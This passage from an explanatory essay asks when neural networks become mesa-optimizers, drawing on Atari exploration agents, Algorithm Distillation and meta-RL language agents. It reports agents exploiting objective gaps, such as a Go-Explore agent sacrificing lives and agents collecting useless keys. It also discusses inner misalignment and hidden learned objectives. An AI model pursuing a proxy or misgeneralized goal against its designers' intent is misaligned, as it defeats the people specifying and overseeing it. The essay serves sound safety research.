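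Some of the planning during play is readable in the agent's notes. In one game, Astra's notes include the line "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered plan for changing two coloured mechanisms. Notes like this record the plan Astra settled on. Any alternatives it compared would be in its private reasoning or in the network's activations, where researchers would need experiments like those on the Sokoban network to find them.

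## What the cases imply for mesa-optimization

Winning a hard-exploration game requires search, but the Atari agents show that the search can happen in training rather than in the trained network. Success at these games is therefore not enough to show that a network is a mesa-optimizer, meaning that it itself searches for outputs that score high on an objective represented inside it. Later work on agents that learn to explore shows when training on these games may still produce networks that search.

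### The argument, premise by premise

The argument runs as follows:

1. Mastering a task with sparse rewards and long action sequences takes a directed search.
2. The final network has to carry out that search.
3. Training keeps networks that master the task.
4. Training therefore keeps networks that search.

The cases support the claim that such tasks take a directed search. DQN and the UCT planner both scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge, while the agents that did well had a human recording, an archive of reached places or a bonus for novelty to direct them. The claim that training keeps successful networks is close to a description of training.

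In the Atari cases, the final network did not have to search for the routes, because a person, a program or the learning algorithm had already found them. This removes a reason to think that these networks search, but they may still do so.

Hubinger and colleagues, who do not rely on the broken premise, suppose that reaching a given level of performance takes a minimum amount of optimization, measured in bits. Each bit cuts the set of candidate policies in half. A blind cliff walk of 20 positions has 2^20 possible button combinations, so finding the correct one takes 20 bits. Either the learning algorithm or the finished network can do this work. With the backward algorithm, training does all of it, about one bit per stage, and the finished table crosses the cliff without searching.

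They expect most current systems to resemble the table, because developers spend far more computation on training a model than on running it. They see chess, Go and shogi as exceptions, where the best programs search at run time. A plain deep Q-network that played chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search.

A weaker form of the failed premise still appears in *Institutional AI* (2026), which lists three pressures that make mesa-optimization likely. One is that tasks requiring planning inherently benefit from internal search. Montezuma's Revenge requires planning, but a search outside the network was enough to solve it. The other two pressures, varied environments and a preference for compact programs, come from Hubinger and colleagues' paper and are harder to dismiss.

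### A toy model of where search pays

Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to show how variety affects where the search takes place. P is the amount of optimization that training can supply, and N is the number of distinct instances of the task. At run time, the network can apply an amount x to whichever instance it faces. Training has to spend f(x) to produce a network capable of that, and it spreads the rest evenly over the instances as ready-made responses. Each instance therefore receives

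(P − f(x))/N + x

and the model assumes that training picks the x that makes this total largest.

The derivative with respect to x is 1 − f′(x)/N, which is zero when f′(x) = N. The term f′(x) is the amount of optimization needed in training to add one more unit of run-time search. The network can use that unit in full on every instance, so across N instances it contributes as much as N units of ready-made responses. Adding search helps as long as the next unit requires less than N units of optimization in training.

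Suppose that P is 10,000, each unit of search costs 50 (so f(x) = 50x), and the network's limited computation caps x at 100.

| Distinct instances (N) | Total with no search (x = 0) | Total with full search (x = 100) | Best x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 5,100 | 0 |
| 50 | 200 | 200 | Every x ties |
| 1,000 | 10 | 105 | 100 |

Because every unit of search requires the same resources, the best choice jumps from no search to full search as N passes 50. If each added unit requires more than the last, the best choice changes gradually. With f(x) = x², the best x satisfies 2x = N, so it is 25 for 50 instances and reaches the cap at 200 instances.

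Nobody has measured f for a real network, so the model gives a direction but no threshold. Hubinger and colleagues say that the model makes many questionable simplifying assumptions. One is that the amount of optimization needed to produce a searcher does not depend on N, on the grounds that a search algorithm looks much the same whatever the problem. Another, which matters more for Atari, is that every instance needs a completely distinct policy.

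### Counting instances in Montezuma's Revenge

The term "instance" is vague, as Hubinger and colleagues admit. An environment can have the same large-scale features every time while its small-scale features are random. They suggest changing the amount of variety at one level while holding the other levels constant.

Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions is an environment of this kind. Its rooms, keys and doors never move, so choosing a route involves only one instance, and the model gives search no advantage there. For the movements, random repeats over 100 actions can fall in 2^100 different patterns, but these need far fewer than 2^100 distinct policies because a jump that starts one step late is nearly the same jump.

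Counting each of the 24 rooms as an instance gives a figure in between. With the invented numbers above, the total is about 417 without search and 308 with full search, so stored responses still do better. The true number of instances is probably lower than 24, because a network that has learned to jump over one skull can use the skill in other rooms.

The model allows for only two outcomes of training, separate responses for each instance or a search at run time, so it leaves out skills that carry over between instances. Policy-based Go-Explore practised reaching many different cells and became much better than random play at finding new ones, but it may only have learned good general habits. Ordinary networks without memory also solved most unfamiliar Sokoban puzzles. Variety therefore makes learned search more likely, but other solutions remain possible.

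### One long maze

In the same paper, Hubinger and colleagues also argue the other way, imagining a network that receives a single long maze and has to output a path through it. A list of every turn would be long, but a general procedure for finding paths has a fairly short description that does not grow with the maze. If training favours short descriptions strongly enough, it might produce a general maze-solver from a single maze.

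In the toy model, there is no reason to search when N = 1. The maze argument gives a different answer because it counts program length, which the toy model leaves out. Montezuma's Revenge is also a single maze, so the maze argument seems to apply to it.

The compression argument applies less well to Atari agents, because the network in the thought experiment receives the whole maze as input, while an Atari agent sees one room at a time. To compare routes through off-screen rooms, the agent would have to store a map of the pyramid, which takes more space than one good route, so compression favours storing the route. It could favour search more within a single room, where everything is visible.

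The strength of the pressure is also uncertain. The agents' learning algorithms reward points and do not directly reward brevity, although neural networks tend to fit simple functions and a small network has to compress what it learns. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear how far realistic training selects for mesa-optimizers.

Limits on computation make search less likely, because a game-playing network has to produce an action every few frames and looking ahead takes many steps of calculation. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to favour heuristics that training has worked out in advance. They also conjecture that, among circuits of logic gates that solve a given problem, neither the smallest nor the shallowest can be a mesa-optimizer. A network with memory is less limited, because it can spread a calculation over several time steps.

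Finally, a series of small improvements during training must be able to produce a network that searches. A partly learned search algorithm may not raise the score at all, while each new habit raises it immediately. The backward algorithm makes habits especially easy to learn because it adds only a short stretch of the game at a time.

### Search that somebody has already supplied

Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that hard-coded search lowers the need for learned search. If designers attach a tree search to a network, the network only has to supply the search's objective, so a second search inside the network adds less.

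This claim concerns search that is part of the model and runs whenever the model acts, as in MuZero, whose tree search can work on whatever position comes up. It does not extend to Go-Explore, whose search is also hard-coded but ends before the network plays, so it leaves answers only for the situations it covered.

In the toy model, a powerful search during training amounts to a larger P, since training finds good responses more easily. But P does not appear in the condition f′(x) = N. If P rises to 100,000 with 1,000 instances, each instance receives 100 without search in the agent and 195 with full search, so search in the agent is still better.

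The extension also assumes that a limited number of units per instance, say 100, is enough for a perfect score. If P is 10,000, only a network that searches can reach that score, but if P is 100,000, stored responses can reach it too, and training no longer favors search. This is plausible for a fixed game that a program has already searched thoroughly, but much less so when new instances keep arriving.

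*Clarifying mesa-optimization* gives an analogy for what such training may leave behind. A chess grandmaster with one second to move probably relies on heuristics instead of searching a tree of variations. Years of play, including slow and explicit searches, shaped those heuristics. MuZero's policy network fits the analogy, because it learned from a tree search and kept most of its strength when Hamrick and colleagues switched the search off during play.

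### Learning from routes and learning from searches

Robustification also trains a network on the results of a search, but the recordings contain only the successful routes. In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022), Laskin, Wang and colleagues trained a network on records of the search itself.

Their method has two stages. First, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm learns each of many related tasks from scratch, and the program saves the complete history of every run, from clumsy first attempts to expert play. Then a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learns to predict each action in those histories. Training minimizes

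−Σ log P(action | history so far, current observation)

The player in each history keeps getting better, so to predict its next action, the transformer has to work out from the history how good the player is and what a slightly better player would do. Laskin and colleagues then froze the weights and gave the network new tasks, starting with an empty history that filled up with its own attempts.

In one of the tasks, Dark Key-to-Door, the agent must find a key and then open a door, as in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. It earns one point for each step, and it knows its own position in a 9-by-9 room but cannot see the key or the door. Training covered fewer than 2,000 of the 81² = 6,561 possible arrangements. The network achieved near-optimal scores on mostly unfamiliar arrangements by exploring over repeated episodes.

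Laskin and colleagues also trained a version, Expert Distillation, on expert play alone. It failed to explore in most tasks. When they gave both versions a record of weak play to continue from, Expert Distillation improved slightly and then stayed at that level, while Algorithm Distillation kept improving until it was optimal or nearly so.

Expert Distillation parallels robustification more closely than Algorithm Distillation does, but not exactly. Unlike Expert Distillation's network, Go-Explore's also practises by trial and error, and it is tested on the game it trained on, so it doesn't need to explore during the test. A better parallel to Algorithm Distillation would be a network that trained on Go-Explore's full exploration logs from many games, including dead ends, and was then tested on a new game.

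In these tasks the trained network tries options and settles on the ones that give reward. This is a search, but it happens in the environment, and the network may not compare anything internally before it acts. The evidence is behavioural, so it does not show that the network explicitly represents an objective.

A test of Algorithm Distillation on ten-armed bandit problems gives a clue about what its network learned to pursue. In training, the reward lay under odd-numbered arms 95 percent of the time, and in the test it lay under even-numbered arms just as often. A network that had only learned to prefer odd-numbered arms would have done badly, but Algorithm Distillation did nearly as well as the bandit algorithm it had learned from. RL², an older method that trains a network directly on the rewards from a run of episodes, did well on the original problems but poorly on the reversed ones.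 So two networks can do equally well in training and still have learned to pursue different things.

The method has serious limits. Apart from the bandits, its episodes last 20 to 50 steps, while ten minutes of an Atari game takes 9,000 actions at four frames each. The network also needs two to four whole episodes in its context to learn well. *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024) adds that producing the histories takes thousands of separate training runs. It also warns that the ability to learn from context can fade as training goes on and the network comes to rely on its weights. A network that had learned to search would then go back to relying on what it had memorized.

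### Agents trained to explore

Later researchers have looked for training data that is easier to obtain. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026) describes the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which learns to predict the best action in a given state from a sample of experience in the same task. *Vintix II* (2026) applied this approach to 46 unseen tasks. Given a few expert demonstrations, the model reached between 78 and 102 percent of the demonstrator's performance in four groups of tasks. This shows that it can learn a task from examples, which is easier than finding the solution by exploring.

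Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, rewarded exploration directly. Their method, LaMer, gives a small language model up to three attempts at each task. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action only with what happens in the same attempt. LaMer credits it with

return in this attempt + 0.6 × return in the next + 0.6² × return in the one after

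If an agent fails twice but wins the third time, its first attempt still earns 0.36 of the final reward. After each failure, the agent writes a reflection that it can read on its next attempt, while its weights stay the same.

The table gives success rates in percent for LaMer and for the strongest ordinary reinforcement learning method in the comparison.

| Task | Ordinary, first try | Ordinary, within three | LaMer, first try | LaMer, within three |
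|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Online shopping | 73.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

On MineSweeper and shopping, LaMer did worse on the first try and much better by the third, as one would expect from an agent that uses early attempts to gather information. It also did better on two kinds of household chore it hadn't trained on, with success rates of 81.0 percent against 58.1 percent on one and 50.2 percent against 36.0 percent on the other.

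Here the agent's habit of exploring is in its weights, but it records its discoveries as text. When Jiang and colleagues kept only the reflections and dropped the transcripts of earlier attempts, success on MineSweeper rose to 80.5 percent. *MAGE* (2026) trains language agents in a similar way to adapt to an opponent over a series of games.

### When to expect a network to search

Training of this kind rewards a network for working something out at run time. A fixed Atari game gives little incentive for that.

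Tasks that keep changing give a strong incentive for mesa-optimizers, because training cannot store the answers in advance. Hubinger and colleagues suggest keeping AI systems to narrow tasks as one way to make mesa-optimizers less likely. A network trained on one Atari game is an extremely narrow system.

A world without saved states also favors planning in the agent, but more weakly. An outside program can no longer easily try thousands of continuations, and some mistakes are permanent, so an agent gains by considering the consequences before it acts. But Agent57 and policy-based Go-Explore both learned to play well without reloading saved states in training. They did so in a fixed world, where slow learning was enough.

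Even when the task is new each time, the search may happen outside the network. MuZero's tree search runs separately from its network, and language models can write search programs for a computer to run. The conditions that most favor learned search are a task that changes every time, no simulator for an outside planner, and a network with memory to work in. Researchers found a plan inside the Sokoban network, which was trained under these conditions.

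Evan Hubinger, the lead author of the 2019 paper, has since linked the danger to long-horizon training. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he recalls giving a talk in early 2024 that put a 20 to 25 percent chance on catastrophe from reinforcement learning that rewards outcomes in tasks involving long-term influence on the world. He worries that such training selects misaligned agents. The Atari cases suggest that a long horizon does not by itself determine whether a network searches, but they give little evidence about which aims such training would favour.

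### Whether search is the right test

The conclusion also depends on treating internal search as the defining feature of a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that they did not know whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective. Definitions based on search remain in use. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), for example, defines the term by optimization inside the model, such as planning.

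The online essay *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow* proposes a wider definition based on the intentional stance, which means interpreting a system as if it had goals. A network would then count as a mesa-optimizer whether or not it searches. *Selection vs Control* points out that a guided missile may track its target with explicit formulae and no search, so it would lack a goal in the narrower mesa-optimizer sense.

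Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that either approach can settle the matter. Suppose a mouse in a maze heads for a piece of cheese. Its goal might be that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and its behavior fits all three. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue that looking inside a system does not remove the problem, because researchers still have to decide what the internal states mean.

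The Atari results raise a further problem for one of the methods they criticize. Xu and Rivera train classifiers to distinguish the activations of models that learned from sparse rewards from those of models that learned from dense rewards, assuming that sparse rewards correspond to goal-directedness. But the sparseness of a game's rewards may reveal little about a network that, like Go-Explore's, learned from routes already found.

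On the wider definition, Go-Explore's final network might well have the goal of collecting treasure, because that description predicts its play in the standard game. The narrower definition is more useful for locating planning, since it refers to a process researchers can look for. For predicting harm, behaviour matters more, because a missile that follows a formula can hit its target without planning.

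### Consequences for safety

When the search runs outside the network, people can read its objective. Go-Explore's basic rule for choosing cells fits on one line, and a researcher can check the routes in its archive before any network learns from them. If the network has learned to search, a researcher would have to find the objective in its activations before reading it.

A readable objective can still be wrong. Policy-based Go-Explore learned to sacrifice lives because losing them did not lower its score. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish outer alignment problems, where the specified objective doesn't match the designers' intentions, from inner alignment problems, where the network's own objective doesn't match the specified one. Keeping the search outside the network removes one source of inner misalignment but doesn't solve the outer problem. MuZero is a mixed case because its search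 procedure is readable but a network predicts the rewards. Hubinger and colleagues note that such predictions can still go wrong in unfamiliar situations.

A network that does no search can also generalize to the wrong goal. Matuschak, in *Ngo et al. The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective (2023)*, summarizes a 2022 experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which agents earned a reward for opening boxes with keys. In training there were more boxes than keys, so it always made sense to collect every key. In the test there were more keys than boxes, and the agents went on collecting keys that they could not use. A habit of heading for the nearest key would be enough to produce this behavior. Search adds competence, since a network that plans can find new ways to reach its goal where a habit would fail.

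Novelty bonuses raise a different concern, that a network might come to value novelty for its own sake. Training can build in a proxy that is easier to pursue than the real objective and usually leads to it. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to a child's dislike of pain. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, and disliking pain is much simpler. *Deep Learning for Physicists* lists curiosity among the human objectives that once went along with leaving more offspring.

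In Agent57, seeking novelty at the expense of points would be an outer alignment problem for most of the 32 policies, because their training reward includes novelty. For the policy rewarded only for points, it would be an inner alignment problem, which could arise because that policy shares its weights with the others. A test could place a treasure within reach in a familiar room and give the agent only enough time to take it or enter a new room. If the points-only policy kept choosing the new room, that would be evidence that it had learned to pursue something other than points, but not that it searches for ways to achieve that goal.

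Finally, a deployed system can optimize even if its network does not. The tree search can do the optimizing in MuZero, and the harness can do it in a system built around a language model. Tests of the network alone would miss this, so developers would also need to test the complete system, with the tools and memory it will have in use, and repeat the test whenever those change. Developers do have some control over an external search or harness, because they can log what it does and switch it off. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably with a search that a network has learned.
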